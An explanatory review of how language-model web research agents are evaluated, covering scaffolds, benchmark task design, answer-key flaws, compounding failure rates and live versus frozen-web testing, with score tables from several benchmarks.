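# Evaluating language-model agents on open-ended web research: task design, scoring and what the results can show

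## What a web research agent is and how a test of one works

A web research agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that searches the web, reads pages and decides what to do next until it produces an answer, a list or a report. In *Deep Research Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) date Google's Gemini Deep Research to December 2024 and the competing products from OpenAI and Perplexity to February 2025. People use these agents for business reports, purchases, historical questions and other work that would otherwise take hours of searching and reading.

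Earlier systems also drew on outside documents, but they followed a fixed procedure called retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetched passages that matched the question and the model wrote its answer from them. An agent, as Huang and colleagues describe it, plans, chooses its tools as it goes and searches again based on what it has read. That freedom makes it useful for research but hard to test, because two attempts at the same question can use entirely different pages and both produce a good answer.

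A benchmark is a set of tasks and a method for scoring them, so that different agents can take the same test. Following an agent through a single question helps show what the test measures.

### One run, from question to answer

*GAIA*, a benchmark for general AI assistants (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), includes a question about a clinical trial that studied the bacterium *H. pylori* in acne patients between January and May 2018. How many people actually enrolled, according to the website of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH)? The correct answer is 90, and an agent might reach it as follows.

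The model first receives the question, some instructions and a list of tools. It writes a short thought, that the number should be in the trial's registry entry, and then makes a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and the input for it. Here the tool is web search and the input is the query "H. pylori acne vulgaris trial 2018". The model cannot reach the internet by itself, so a program around it sends the query to a search engine and passes back a list of results, each with a title, a link and a line or two of text. Suppose the top results are journal articles. The model opens one with a second tool, which fetches the page and returns the passages closest to a question that the model supplies. The article gives a number of patients, but for another trial, so the model revises its query and restricts it to the NIH's trial registry. The right entry is now in the list. The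 model opens it, finds the enrolment figure and answers "90".

*Towards a Realistic Long-Term Benchmark for Open-Web Research Agents* (Mühlbacher, Bosse and Phillips, 2024) gives examples of the tool results a model has to work from in a real test. A search for "current CEO of OpenAI" returned a ready-made answer followed by ranked and mostly dated hits. The page-reading tool took the address of OpenAI's Wikipedia article, a question about the most influential people at the company and a request for six excerpts. It returned lists of directors and investors with scraps of page formatting still in them.

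The whole attempt is one *run*. The sequence of queries and pages is its *search path*, and the full record (any visible thoughts, tool calls, returned pages and the final answer) is its *trace*. The *scaffold* is the program around the model. It consists of prompts, tools, memory, planning steps and any sub-agents, which are further copies of a model that handle parts of the job.

The simplest common scaffold is the ReAct loop, which Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, introduced. It repeats three steps: thought, action, observation. In their notation the agent at step $t$ has a context

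$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

which is everything it has observed ($o$) and done ($a$) so far, and it picks the next action with probability $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. A thought counts as a special action. It changes nothing outside the model and brings back no observation; it only joins the context, where it can steer later steps. In the original version the agent had three other actions, all on Wikipedia: search for an entry, look up a string within it, and finish with an answer.

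Each choice the agent makes depends on the whole context, so a different snippet in the second step can change the rest of the run. Yao and colleagues read a sample of failed runs by hand and attributed 23% of them to searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model struggled to recover.

Newer models that reason before they reply need a slightly different loop. In *Deep Research Bench*, a benchmark of analyst-style web tasks, Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025) found that these models often rejected prompts that told them to write out a thought. The researchers therefore dropped the separate thought step and let the models reason while choosing an action. They also capped each run at 50 actions, but agents seldom reached that limit, and an average trace had 5 to 15 turns of the loop.

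Other scaffolds keep an explicit plan, or put one model in charge of several sub-agents. The same model can behave quite differently in each of them, which is why a test result never belongs to the model alone. In the words of Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, to evaluate an agent is to evaluate "the harness and the model working together". ("Harness" is another word for scaffold. Anthropic also calls a run a trial and a trace a transcript.)

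### From a task to a comparison

A test begins with a **task**. For the acne question, someone had to write the wording and store the *answer key*, the correct answer that a grader compares with the output. Errors can arise at this stage because a question that looks clear to its writer may have two defensible answers. Mialon and colleagues mention questions that rely on a web page but don't specify which version. They had two more people answer each question independently, then repaired or dropped the questions where the answers differed.

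The **environment** is the web that the agent can see. On the live web, pages change and disappear, and search results can change from one minute to the next. Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof (2025), in *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, got a different ranking of pages each time they submitted the same query, so they sent every query several times and kept the links that came up most often. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *BrowseComp-Plus* that a test using live search also measures the agent's skill and the search engine's quality together. Some benchmarks therefore use a *frozen web*, a stored set of pages that every agent searches instead of the live web.

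The outcome of a **run** depends partly on chance. Mühlbacher and colleagues name three causes: language models are not fully deterministic, even with the randomness setting at zero; search results change; and small differences in input lead to vastly different behaviour, which in their experience accounts for most of the variation. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) treats success on a given *GAIA* question as a random event whose probability is to be estimated from many runs. Technical problems also affect scores. When an agent returned its answer in an invalid format, Bosse and colleagues retried at least ten times before recording a zero, so a zero can reflect a formatting error rather than poor research.

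The agent's output then goes to **grading**. If the output is a number or a name, a short program can compare it with the key. But the program will reject "MIT" where the key has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", so many benchmarks use a *model grader*, a language model that decides whether the output matches the key or meets a criterion. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an early case, used GPT-4 to judge whether, for example, "2h58min" and "2:58" are the same travel time. A model grader can handle such variants, but it can also accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. Even a perfect comparison with the key would give the same mark to an agent that guessed "90" and one that found the registry entry.

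**Averaging** combines many marks into one score, usually the mean over tasks, and over runs where there are several. Chance affects the score more when there are fewer tasks. In a test of 20 equally weighted questions, one lucky correct answer raises the mean by five percentage points. Bosse and colleagues compare agents within one type of task but warn against comparing scores across types. A higher mean for finding numbers than for deriving them does not show that an agent is better at finding them, because the two sets of questions differ in too many other ways.

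The last step is the **comparison**, which is what most readers want from a benchmark. A difference between two agents' scores is evidence about their models only if the agents had the same scaffold, tools, environment and budget, and often they did not. The commercial products in *Deep Research Bench* could not connect to the frozen web that the other agents used, so they searched the live web. Another useful comparison is with the same model without tools. Bosse and colleagues ran this control to see how far a model could "remember or hallucinate its way" to the right answer.

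### Two senses of "open-ended"

Researchers call web research open-ended for two separate reasons, and the choice of grading method depends on which one they mean.

Some tasks are open-ended only in the route an agent can take to the answer. Allabadi and colleagues quote an example from BrowseComp, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025. The question asks for the title of a short-lived television series of the 1990s. One of its actors was born in Tennessee, another was an immigrant from the Caribbean, and a third had a father who spent more than three decades in law enforcement. An agent could start with lists of cancelled series and check their casts, or start with actors from Tennessee and go through their credits. Either route is acceptable, and the answer is a single title that anyone can check quickly. The *GAIA* score leaves out the trace because Mialon and colleagues saw no obvious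 and simple way to grade different paths to the same answer.

In the other sense, the answer is open too. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who wants to move into a career with strong future growth and asks what to consider. The agent has to work out which considerations matter, such as pay, retraining and how reliable the growth forecasts are, and two excellent replies might share hardly a sentence. Such replies can't be graded against an answer key, so evaluators usually use a *rubric*, a fixed list of criteria for one task, each judged separately and often weighted. If the task is to compare two things and recommend one, a criterion might be that the reply compares them on relevant traits and makes a clear recommendation. Other criteria cover what a well-informed reader would expect without asking, such as side effects in an explanation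 of a medical treatment. Each task in *ResearchRubrics* has between 20 and 43 criteria.

Even with a rubric, someone has to decide what makes a good report, and the decision differs from task to task. The task generator in *QUEST* (2026) gives insight the largest weight, 0.34, for a strategic analysis of a folding iPhone, but shifts weight towards completeness and following instructions for a how-to guide about a stock index. Wording the task takes similar judgement. *From Simple QA to Deep Research* (2026) warns that too broad a scope leaves the target unbounded, while too narrow a scope reduces the task to a checklist.

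The border between the two is not always clear. One task in *Deep Research Bench* is to list the functioning satellites that accidental high-speed collisions have affected. Each satellite on the list can be checked, so the task has a kind of answer key, but nobody can be certain that the key is complete. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that a person can spend hours or days on this type of task and still be unsure whether they missed something. An agent could therefore lose marks for finding a satellite that the key omits.

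### From copied websites to whole reports

In the short history of these tests, the main change has been that designers gave up control, first over the agent's environment and then over the answer.

Many early tests ran on simplified or cached websites and graded an agent by how closely its actions matched a reference sequence. Zhou and colleagues objected that cached sites prevent an agent from exploring beyond the saved pages, and that matching a reference sequence penalises other valid routes. Their *WebArena* consists of working copies of four kinds of site (a shop, a forum, a code-hosting platform and a content management system), along with tools such as a map and a copy of Wikipedia. They used copies because real sites block bots with CAPTCHAs and change without notice, so agents tested at different times would face different tests. Typical tasks include finding out when the user last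 bought shampoo and asking on the forum whether one needs a car in New York. For tasks that change something on a site, a program then checks the site for that change.

This tested navigation fairly but involved little research. Mialon and colleagues argued in late 2023 that closed environments risk measuring how well an assistant has learned particular interfaces. They used the open web and controlled the answers instead, writing 466 questions that each have one short, factual answer. Other benchmark designers were choosing tasks that are increasingly hard for people, such as writing a book, and it was unclear who would grade the results. Mialon and colleagues also wanted tasks that are tedious to do but quick to check, which they compared to the computing puzzles known as proof of work. The questions are somewhat artificial because they include enough detail that only one answer fits, whereas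 a real user would ask something vaguer and hope for a well-sourced reply. They acknowledged this and left under-specified questions for later work.

BrowseComp kept short answers but made the questions harder. Allabadi and colleagues explain that this was needed because language models had become nearly perfect on older sets of multi-step questions such as HotpotQA, which also stayed within Wikipedia. Question writers picked a person, place or thing, chose properties that together fit nothing else, and turned those properties into a question. They kept a question only if another person could not solve it within ten minutes and the models of the day also failed. The result was 1,266 questions that are hard to answer and easy to mark. BrowseComp is a strong test of persistence in searching, but few people need to answer questions of this kind, such as identifying a television series from the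 career of an actor's father. Mühlbacher and colleagues had already complained in 2024 that the tasks in web benchmarks made up no meaningful part of any real job, and *Deep Research Bench* grew out of their attempt to use analysts' work instead.

By mid-2025 the commercial products were writing long reports with citations, and tests with one-line answers could not measure how good those reports were. *DeepResearch Bench* (a different benchmark from *Deep Research Bench*) contains 100 tasks in 22 fields. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) graded the whole report because earlier tests had covered browsing or writing but not the two together, and because the products' inner workings are hidden, so the report is the main thing an outsider can judge. They based the mix of topics on a log of about 96,000 real user queries, to keep the tasks close to what people want from these agents.

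The tasks had no definitive answers, so Du and colleagues had a language model write the criteria for each task and score each report by comparing it with a reference report written by a commercial agent. Sharma and colleagues thought this was circular because models were setting the standard for other models. Later in 2025, they had people write and review all 2,593 criteria for *ResearchRubrics*, a benchmark of 101 tasks that took more than 2,800 hours of human labour in total.

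## How research tasks are written and checked

A good research task is one that somebody would want done, that a grader can check, and whose answer stays true for as long as the test is in use. Few tasks have all three qualities. Designers start from client work, published analyses, users' queries or an obscure fact, and the starting point largely determines which quality they have to compromise on.

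### Tasks taken from real research

FutureSearch, a company that does AI-assisted research for clients, built *Deep Research Bench*, a benchmark of 89 tasks in eight categories. About 40% of the tasks come from its client work. Each of these reflects a real need, and skilled people have worked out the answer. But the mix of topics depends on who the clients are. The company also uses the tasks to improve its own research tools, so a high score for one of those tools would mean less than the same score for an outsider's. Bosse and colleagues publish only eight sample tasks, to keep the rest out of training data, so outsiders can't check most of the answers.

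About another 25% of the tasks come from in-depth research already on the web, such as Epoch AI's data on AI models and analyses by the consultancy Deloitte. The test blocks the page that contains the analysis, and the agent has to reach the same conclusions from other sources. This is an easy way to get expert answers, but it works only if the tester controls what the agent can open. Bosse and colleagues could not control this in the commercial products, so they left these tasks out when testing those products. On Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* leaderboard, all 130 tasks come from review articles that the agent may not consult, and it earns credit only by rediscovering their findings. However, the agent may still find pages that summarise a blocked article, and it will lose marks if it reaches a different but defensible conclusion.

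FutureSearch's researchers invented the remaining 35%. They aimed for questions that were interesting, suitably hard and close to real research, though they say that one question, about Pokémon, may be an exception.

Tasks can also come from users' queries. The search company Perplexity made the 100 tasks in *DRACO* (2026) from requests to its own research agent. It sampled 1,000 English queries from September and October 2025 that looked difficult because the user had given the agent's previous response a thumbs-down or reacted badly afterwards. A language model removed personal details and reduced ambiguity, then added context, such as the user's profession and the format of the report, and widened the scope. For example, a query about the pay of Google's chief executive might become a comparison of Google, Meta and Apple. Another filter then kept only tasks of limited scope for which several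 experts would agree on what a good answer looks like. Finally, Perplexity sampled 100 tasks to match the mix of fields in real use, and experts reviewed them.

Every *DRACO* task therefore began as a real user's query, but no user submitted it in its final form. Perplexity's own agent was among those tested, so the way the tasks were made could also affect the results. Choosing queries that this agent had handled badly should put it at a disadvantage. However, the added context follows patterns that Perplexity had seen in successful sessions with its product, which could help the agent.

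*LiveAgentBench* (2026) also starts from users' questions, but its annotators may alter a question if the answer is open-ended. They must then check that the new task still resembles the original. In *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a language model generates personas, such as a specialist in some field, and writes tasks that these people might want done. The designers dropped tasks that a model could answer well without searching, which left 155. Generating tasks this way is quick and easy to repeat, but it relies on how well the model predicts what such people need.

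### What the eight categories demand

The categories in *Deep Research Bench* are pieces of an analyst's job, separated so that each can have its own kind of answer.

| Category (number of tasks) | Example | Main demand on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Find Number (18) | Total Class II recalls of medical devices by the US regulator, the FDA | Reject figures that are out of date or use a slightly different definition |
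| Find Dataset (12) | Yearly number of stock-market flotations priced at $5 or more, 1980–2024 | Refine the search terms and keep looking after finding roughly relevant data |
| Find Original Source (11) | The origin of a claim that clicks on phishing links rose 190% in 2024 | Follow citations back and notice when a source is only repeating another |
| Validate Claim (12) | Whether a typical ChatGPT query uses at least ten times the energy of a Google search | Weigh the evidence and turn it into a probability |
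| Derive Number (10) | Accounts of chess masters and grandmasters that chess.com closed in 2024 | Find a formula, then its inputs, and change the plan if an input is missing |
| Gather Evidence (9) | How hard the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark are | Plan a systematic search and pick out the few informative items |
| Populate Reference Class (10) | Satellites that accidental collisions have affected | Find candidates, verify each one and decide when to stop |
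| Compile Dataset (7) | US software developer jobs for each year from 2019 to 2023, with sources | Combine several of the skills above, often row by row |

In Find Number tasks, the correct answer is sometimes that no reliable figure exists. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) deliberately includes such items. When asked for a figure that a company doesn't disclose, Qwen 3.6 Plus gave a precise number from an anonymous blog, while Claude Opus 4.7 correctly answered that the figure was not available.

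In Validate Claim tasks, five articles may give the same number because they all copied it from one place, so the agent has to work out whether its sources are independent. The claim may also be vague. For example, a claim about the energy used by ChatGPT may not specify whether it includes requests that other programs send to the model. An agent should notice such ambiguities and account for them in the probability it gives.

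Gather Evidence is harder because the instructions leave out steps the agent may need to take. To judge a company's prospects, for example, it may need to list the company's main lines of business and search for the recent performance of each. Bosse and colleagues kept the prompts to a few sentences because people usually write short requests to a chat product. Short prompts make the test more realistic, but a low score may then reflect a poor guess about what the researchers wanted.

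### Working backwards from an answer

A question writer can start with the answer rather than with a need, as BrowseComp's writers did. An invented example shows the steps.

1. The writer picks an obscure but documented item, say a novel called *The Salt Ledger*.
2. From separate web pages, the writer collects facts about it. It came out in the 1970s, its author had trained as a vet, its publisher closed within three years, and its Finnish translator later entered parliament.
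3. The writer turns these facts into a question without names: which novel of the 1970s had an author who trained as a vet, a publisher that closed within three years, and a Finnish translator who later entered parliament?
4. The writer tries the easy routes, such as searching for the main phrases and giving the question to current models and another person. If anyone finds the title quickly, the writer adds a condition or makes a clue vaguer.
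5. The writer looks for other novels that fit and, if there is one, adds a fact that rules it out.

For the fourth step, BrowseComp set a ten-minute limit for human solvers. According to *LakeQA* (2026), which reviews the benchmark, BrowseComp also required that up to five simple searches not reveal the answer.

The question is hard because the solver has to identify the novel from facts that the writer found by starting with the novel. Each fact was a few clicks away for the writer, but no website lists novels by the later careers of their translators. The solver could collect the names of vets who wrote fiction and check each one's publishers and translators, which could take hours. But once someone proposes *The Salt Ledger*, anyone can confirm the four facts in minutes, and a grader only has to compare the title with the answer key.

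*FineVerify* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared finding answers with checking them. On xbench-DeepSearch, a set of hard search questions, GPT-5-mini answered 45.0% correctly in a single run. The model then checked four candidate answers to each question, testing each candidate against each condition separately. When at least one candidate was correct, it picked a correct one 80.3% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of checking, because the second figure excludes questions for which no run found the answer.

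The same asymmetry lets a second valid answer go unnoticed. Suppose publishers brought out 20,000 other novels in the 1970s. If 1 in 200 had a vet as author, 1 in 50 came from a publisher that soon closed, and 1 in 100 had a translator who entered parliament, and if these properties are unrelated, the expected number of accidental matches is

$$\frac{20{,}000}{200 \times 50 \times 100} = 0.02.$$

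Now the writer makes the question harder by changing "trained as a vet" to "worked with animals", which fits 1 author in 20. The expected number of other novels that fit rises to 0.2, so there is nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one exists. Confirming that *The Salt Ledger* meets the conditions won't reveal whether another novel does too. If one does, an agent that answers with it will be marked wrong, and the marking error will attract little attention because people expect wrong answers to hard questions.

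Questions written by the backwards method often have more than one valid answer. For *BrowseComp-ZH*, Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) had ten people with postgraduate degrees use this method to write 480 questions for the Chinese web. They removed 76 as too easy, then had several strong AI agents attempt the other 404 and checked by hand whether any alternative answer also met all the conditions. They found such an answer for 115 questions (28%). This is probably an undercount, because the check could only catch alternatives that an agent proposed.

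A question can be flawed even when checkers have found evidence for its stored answer. For *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen and colleagues had students check BrowseComp answers against documents, clue by clue. Of 1,005 questions, 830 passed. Most of the others failed for lack of evidence, which doesn't prove that their answers were wrong. Zhao and colleagues later examined 200 of the questions that had passed and found 10 errors. The stored answer to one question was an esports player's former team, Jin Air Green Wings, but the player had also been on two other teams. The writer of another question had confused the author of an article with a medal winner of the same name.

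*LiveDRBench*, a set of 100 tasks, applies the backwards method to existing datasets. In *Characterizing Deep Research*, Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) call this problem inversion. They start with a problem in which a model reads a scientific paper and extracts information such as the measured properties of a material. The inverted task supplies the properties (such as a direct band gap of 3.37 electronvolts and an exciton binding energy of 60 millielectronvolts), and the agent has to find the material and a paper that reports it. New papers can supply new tasks in the same way. The benchmark also uses official reports on flight incidents and lists such as films that meet several criteria. Other tasks use invented research abstracts that combine ideas from several real papers, and the agent has to identify those papers.

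Java and colleagues treat extra answers differently from Zhou, Leon and colleagues. If a question has another valid answer, they tighten the question or add the answer to the key. For the list tasks, which involve examining 80 to 140 items to find the 8 to 30 that qualify, they build the key with a program that collects data from websites, then add valid items that the tested agents found and the program missed. This approach keeps good questions that a stricter rule would exclude, but it also makes the key depend on which agents were tested.

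### Why longer tasks are harder

A task can be hard because its answer is obscure, but also because it has many parts. Deriving one number usually means finding several others first. If an agent finds each of $n$ facts with probability $p$, and success on one has no bearing on success on another, the probability of finding them all is

$$P(\text{all found}) = p^n.$$

If a task requires five facts and an agent gets each one right with probability $p = 0.8$, independently of the others, it gets all five right with probability $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. It therefore fails about two-thirds of such tasks. Raising $p$ to 0.9 increases the probability of success to 0.59, so tasks with several parts magnify small differences between agents.

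Bosse and colleagues make this point about Derive Number, but they mistakenly calculate the task's failure rate by raising the failure rate for a single number to the power of the number of terms. With a failure rate of 0.2 and five terms, this would give 0.0003, and longer tasks would almost never fail. The correct failure rate is $1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$. Their practical conclusion that a good agent looks for a formula with few terms still holds, because using two terms instead of five raises the chance of success from 0.33 to 0.64.

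In practice, finding one figure is often not independent of finding the others. If all five are in one annual report, an agent that finds the report has them all, so its chance of getting all five is close to 0.8. An implausible total can also lead the agent to go back and correct a figure. A shared budget can lower the chance, because an agent that uses most of it on two figures may have too little left for the other three.

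An agent's average success rate on single facts can also give a misleading estimate of how many tasks it completes. Suppose each task requires five facts, and an agent always finds the facts in half of the tasks but finds each fact in the other half with an independent probability of 0.6. Its average for single facts is 0.8, which would give a completion rate of $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$ if every fact were equally hard to find, but it actually completes $(1 + 0.6^5)/2 \approx 54\%$ of the tasks.

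A more careful version multiplies the probability $q_i$ of completing each step given that all the earlier steps succeeded. For a fixed series of necessary steps, this product needs no assumption of independence. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose it as a baseline for long tasks. The tester starts the agent from checkpoints at which the earlier steps are already complete, measures each $q_i$, and compares the product with the agent's success on the whole task:

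$$\Gamma_H = \ln \frac{P_{\text{expected}}}{P_{\text{observed}}}, \qquad P_{\text{expected}} = \prod_i q_i.$$

The horizon residual, $\Gamma_H$, is positive when an agent does worse on a full task than we would expect from its success rates on the parts. Suppose an agent finds each of five figures 80% of the time when it starts from a checkpoint, but completes the whole task only 15% of the time. The expected success rate is $0.8^5 \approx 0.328$, so the residual is $\ln(0.328/0.15) \approx 0.78$. The agent might have done worse because irrelevant page text filled its context or because it lost track of the goal, and it would take further experiments to tell which.

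None of the studies reviewed in this position paper carries out the whole procedure. Its most direct evidence comes from coding agents. In the ChainSWE benchmark, agents worked through chains of software bugs. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each one started from correct code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Of 663 failures later in the chains, 318 were on bugs that the same systems could fix from correct code. Each bug was counted separately, so the drop was not just due to needing more successes in a row. The drop may differ in size for web research, because a coding agent's mistakes stay in the code it has to work with, whereas a web agent leaves the pages it reads unchanged and carries forward only its own context.

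### Checking that a question works

The most direct check is to have another person do the task. For *FinFIRST* (2026), a benchmark of financial research, a second finance expert solves every question from scratch, finding the documents, confirming their versions and repeating the calculation. Several current models then attempt each question, which can expose ambiguous wording or outdated evidence, but experts make all the decisions. *LiveAgentBench* has two people answer without any reference, and a third steps in if they disagree. Agreement shows that both understood the question the same way and that it can be solved. It is weaker evidence that the answer is unique, because two people may take the same obvious route and stop at the same answer.

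Designers largely can't use this check for backwards questions, because they deliberately keep the ones that other people can't solve quickly. They have to rely on the writer's evidence instead. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), writers record every page they visit, and separate reviewers follow the record and confirm each condition. Several language models then produce a pool of other possible answers, which the reviewers test by hand. Three more people attempt the question, and the designers discard it if any of them succeeds within 30 minutes. The main evidence that a question can be solved is therefore the writer's record, which shows that a route to the answer exists but not that someone who doesn't already know the answer could find it.

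Automatic checks cost less but miss more flaws. In *EvoBrowseComp*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use AI agents to write questions about recent events. To detect questions with more than one correct answer, they have six models attempt each question three times and discard the question if more than 80% of the 18 attempts (at least 15) give the same "wrong" answer. A valid alternative reached in half the attempts would therefore go undetected. People then reviewed 400 of the finished questions, working from the evidence the agents had collected because answering from scratch would have been too hard. They found that 87.8% of the questions had correct evidence, clear wording and an answer that followed from the evidence. The flaws in the rest limit how much a high score can mean.

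Lists need a different check, because the answer key has to be complete as well as correct. *CMASS* (2026), a benchmark on a fixed collection of documents, accepts a list as complete if a document gives the full list or its size, or if someone has checked every member of a limited set, such as the countries of a continent. Otherwise it requires a recorded search that turns up nothing more, which it acknowledges is not proof. Excluding a candidate requires a fact showing which condition it fails; finding no evidence about it is not enough.

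### Realism and answers that stay true

A question that is clear and has one answer when it is written can still become invalid later. *DRBENCHER* (2026) generates questions automatically from databases, and expert reviewers judged only 76% of 354 questions valid. The most common problem, with 30 cases, was outdated or incorrect data, especially from company filings whose figures change every quarter. The second most common, with 24 cases, was a description that didn't identify one specific thing.

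A task's difficulty can also change. Java and colleagues give the example of listing every Oscar-winning film adapted from a book by a woman. This requires research until somebody publishes the list, after which a single search is enough.

The answers to questions about old, settled facts don't change, but models may have already learned them in training. In tests for *LiveBrowseComp*, the model MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts without search tools. *LiveBrowseComp* therefore uses 335 questions that each depend on an obscure fact less than 90 days old. Since recent facts are also the most likely to change, it excludes box-office totals, league standings and anything else that is still changing. The resulting questions have checkable answers but are often contrived. In one, the solver has to work out the name of a piece of software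 from clues involving a solar eclipse, the acronym of the World Health Organization and a bird that builds a nest. The questions also become less useful as newer models are trained on the same facts.

Realistic tasks tend to be hard to check. Bosse and colleagues give the example of compiling the current prices of the leading language models. The prices keep changing, which makes the task useful but also means that any stored answer soon goes out of date. Which models count as leading is also a matter of judgement, so two careful analysts could produce different tables.

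Forecasting questions about past events avoid some of these compromises. FutureSearch's BTF-3 benchmark has 2,386 such questions, which agents research using stored web pages before giving a forecast. Forecasts have real uses, and the recorded outcomes won't change. But a single outcome is weak evidence about the quality of the research behind a forecast, since an event that a careful agent rightly gives a 70% chance will not happen three times in ten. The method also works only if none of the stored pages reveals what happened.

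## Testing on the live web or on a stored copy

The live web changes, so scores from tests run on different days are hard to compare. Using a stored copy makes scores easier to compare, but it also changes the task, more for some agents than for others.

### What changes between two runs

Suppose one agent attempts the *Deep Research Bench* task on FDA medical device recalls in March, and another attempts the same task in September. By September the correct total may have changed, because the FDA keeps issuing recalls. A trade magazine may have published the figure, the FDA may have moved its database, or a site that was open in March may have started blocking bots. The search engine may also rank the same pages differently. Chen and colleagues point out that commercial search services don't disclose their ranking methods, which can change.

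Changes in the live web undermine comparisons made months apart. Suppose one agent scored 45% on a benchmark in March and another scored 50% in September. If the first agent would have scored 49% in September, four points of the five-point gap come from changes in the web and one from the difference between the agents. The tester can find this out only by running the first agent again, which may be impossible if its developer has withdrawn the model or updated the product.

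Chen and colleagues describe these changes but don't measure how much the changes affect scores. But when the researchers kept the documents fixed and switched only the search engine, GPT-5's accuracy shifted by 14 percentage points. Switching engines is probably a bigger change than a search company would make in six months, but the result suggests that ranking can matter as much as the choice between two good models.

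Running both agents in the same week removes most of the problem for those two agents. It doesn't help a public leaderboard, which adds new models for years.

### How RetroSearch works

FutureSearch built a frozen web called RetroSearch for *Deep Research Bench*, so that models released months apart could work from the same pages. Bosse and colleagues describe how it works:

1. **Crawl in advance.** When the researchers create a task, a program searches for background on the subject, uses the results to generate more specific searches, and expands those in turn. For a task about the most notable cybersecurity incidents between 2015 and 2024, it would look for major ransomware attacks, annual security reports and estimates of financial damage, among other things. It then saves the pages it finds. The median is about 10,000 pages for a Validate Claim task and 111,000 for a Gather Evidence task.
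2. **Run a live search.** When an agent sends a query during the test, RetroSearch passes it to Serper, a service that returns Google results.
3. **Drop pages that are not stored.** RetroSearch looks up each result in its own database and then in other archives, such as Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. It removes any result that has no stored copy.
4. **Rewrite the snippets.** A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, writes a new snippet for each remaining result from the first 5,096 characters of the stored page.
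5. **Return the rest.** The agent receives the results in Google's usual format. If it opens one, it gets the stored text.

The researchers didn't use an agent for the crawl because an agent would have saved the pages useful to it, which could have favoured similar agents in the test.

RetroSearch freezes the pages but not their order, because the second step uses Google's current ranking. Suppose a query returns ten links when the benchmark is new, and RetroSearch has stored nine of them. A year later, four newer pages may have pushed four of the stored ones out of the top ten. The agent would then receive only five results, possibly without the one it needs. Bosse and colleagues also warn that the current order may give the agent hints about which pages have since turned out to be relevant. They assume this effect is minimal but have not tested it.

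The new snippets also change the task. A Google snippet usually shows a passage that matches the query, while RetroSearch bases its snippets on the start of the page. If the figure an agent needs is halfway down a long report, the snippet won't contain it, so the agent has to open the page.

### Live and frozen scores side by side

Bosse and colleagues ran eleven agents on both the live web and a stored copy within two months, using the same ReAct scaffold with models available in spring 2025. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

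| Model | Live web | Frozen web | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.51 | 0.46 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, non-thinking | 0.48 | 0.39 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.46 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, non-thinking | 0.41 | 0.34 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
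| Mistral Small | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.27 | 0.23 | −0.04 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.20 | 0.24 | +0.04 |

The frozen web seems to be slightly harder. Nine of the eleven agents scored lower on it, and the average drop across all eleven was 0.03. If freezing made no difference, each agent would be as likely to gain as to lose, and the probability of nine or more losses would be

$$\frac{55 + 11 + 1}{2^{11}} \approx 0.03.$$

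Missing pages are one likely cause, but the comparison can't separate them from the rewritten snippets or from changes in the live web.

The agents rank in a similar order on the live web and the frozen web, with a rank correlation of about 0.92 (1 would mean identical orders). The same five agents are at the top in both, followed by the two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and then the same four weaker models. Agents change places only within these groups. On the live web o3 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.06, while on the frozen web they tied. Each agent attempted each of the 89 tasks only twice, so a difference of that size could be due to luck. Testing on the frozen web can therefore distinguish a strong agent from a weak one, but it can't show which of the top few is best on the live web.

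Bosse and colleagues nevertheless treat the frozen scores as the official ones for later comparisons, because the live scores will go out of date. This is reasonable for a leaderboard, as long as readers don't take a lead of a few hundredths as evidence that an agent would also do better on the live web.

### Swapping the search engine

*BrowseComp-Plus* keeps both the pages and their search rankings fixed. Its 830 questions come with a collection of 100,195 documents, which agents search with an engine that the tester runs locally, so the same query returns the same results whenever the test is run.

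Each question averages about six verified supporting documents and 76 misleading ones. To collect the misleading documents, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries and saved up to 100 Google results for each query. One question asks for a publication about culinary traditions and innovations by three authors, one of them an assistant professor in West Bengal. Its simpler queries might bring up other work on food and other professors in West Bengal. These pages match part of the question, so an agent has to check the remaining clues before rejecting them.

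When the documents are fixed, a tester can change the search engine without changing the agent. Chen and colleagues compared BM25, an older method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a language model that represents texts as lists of numbers so that it can match a query to a document with a similar meaning but different words. The table gives each agent's accuracy with and without a search tool, and its average number of searches per question.

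| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with BM25 (searches) | Accuracy with Qwen3-Embedding-8B (searches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% (23.2) | 70.1% (21.7) |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% (25.9) | 63.5% (24.0) |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 3.1% | 28.7% (19.5) | 42.9% (18.4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 19.0% (7.4) | 28.7% (6.0) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4% | 15.5% (11.2) | 36.1% (10.2) |
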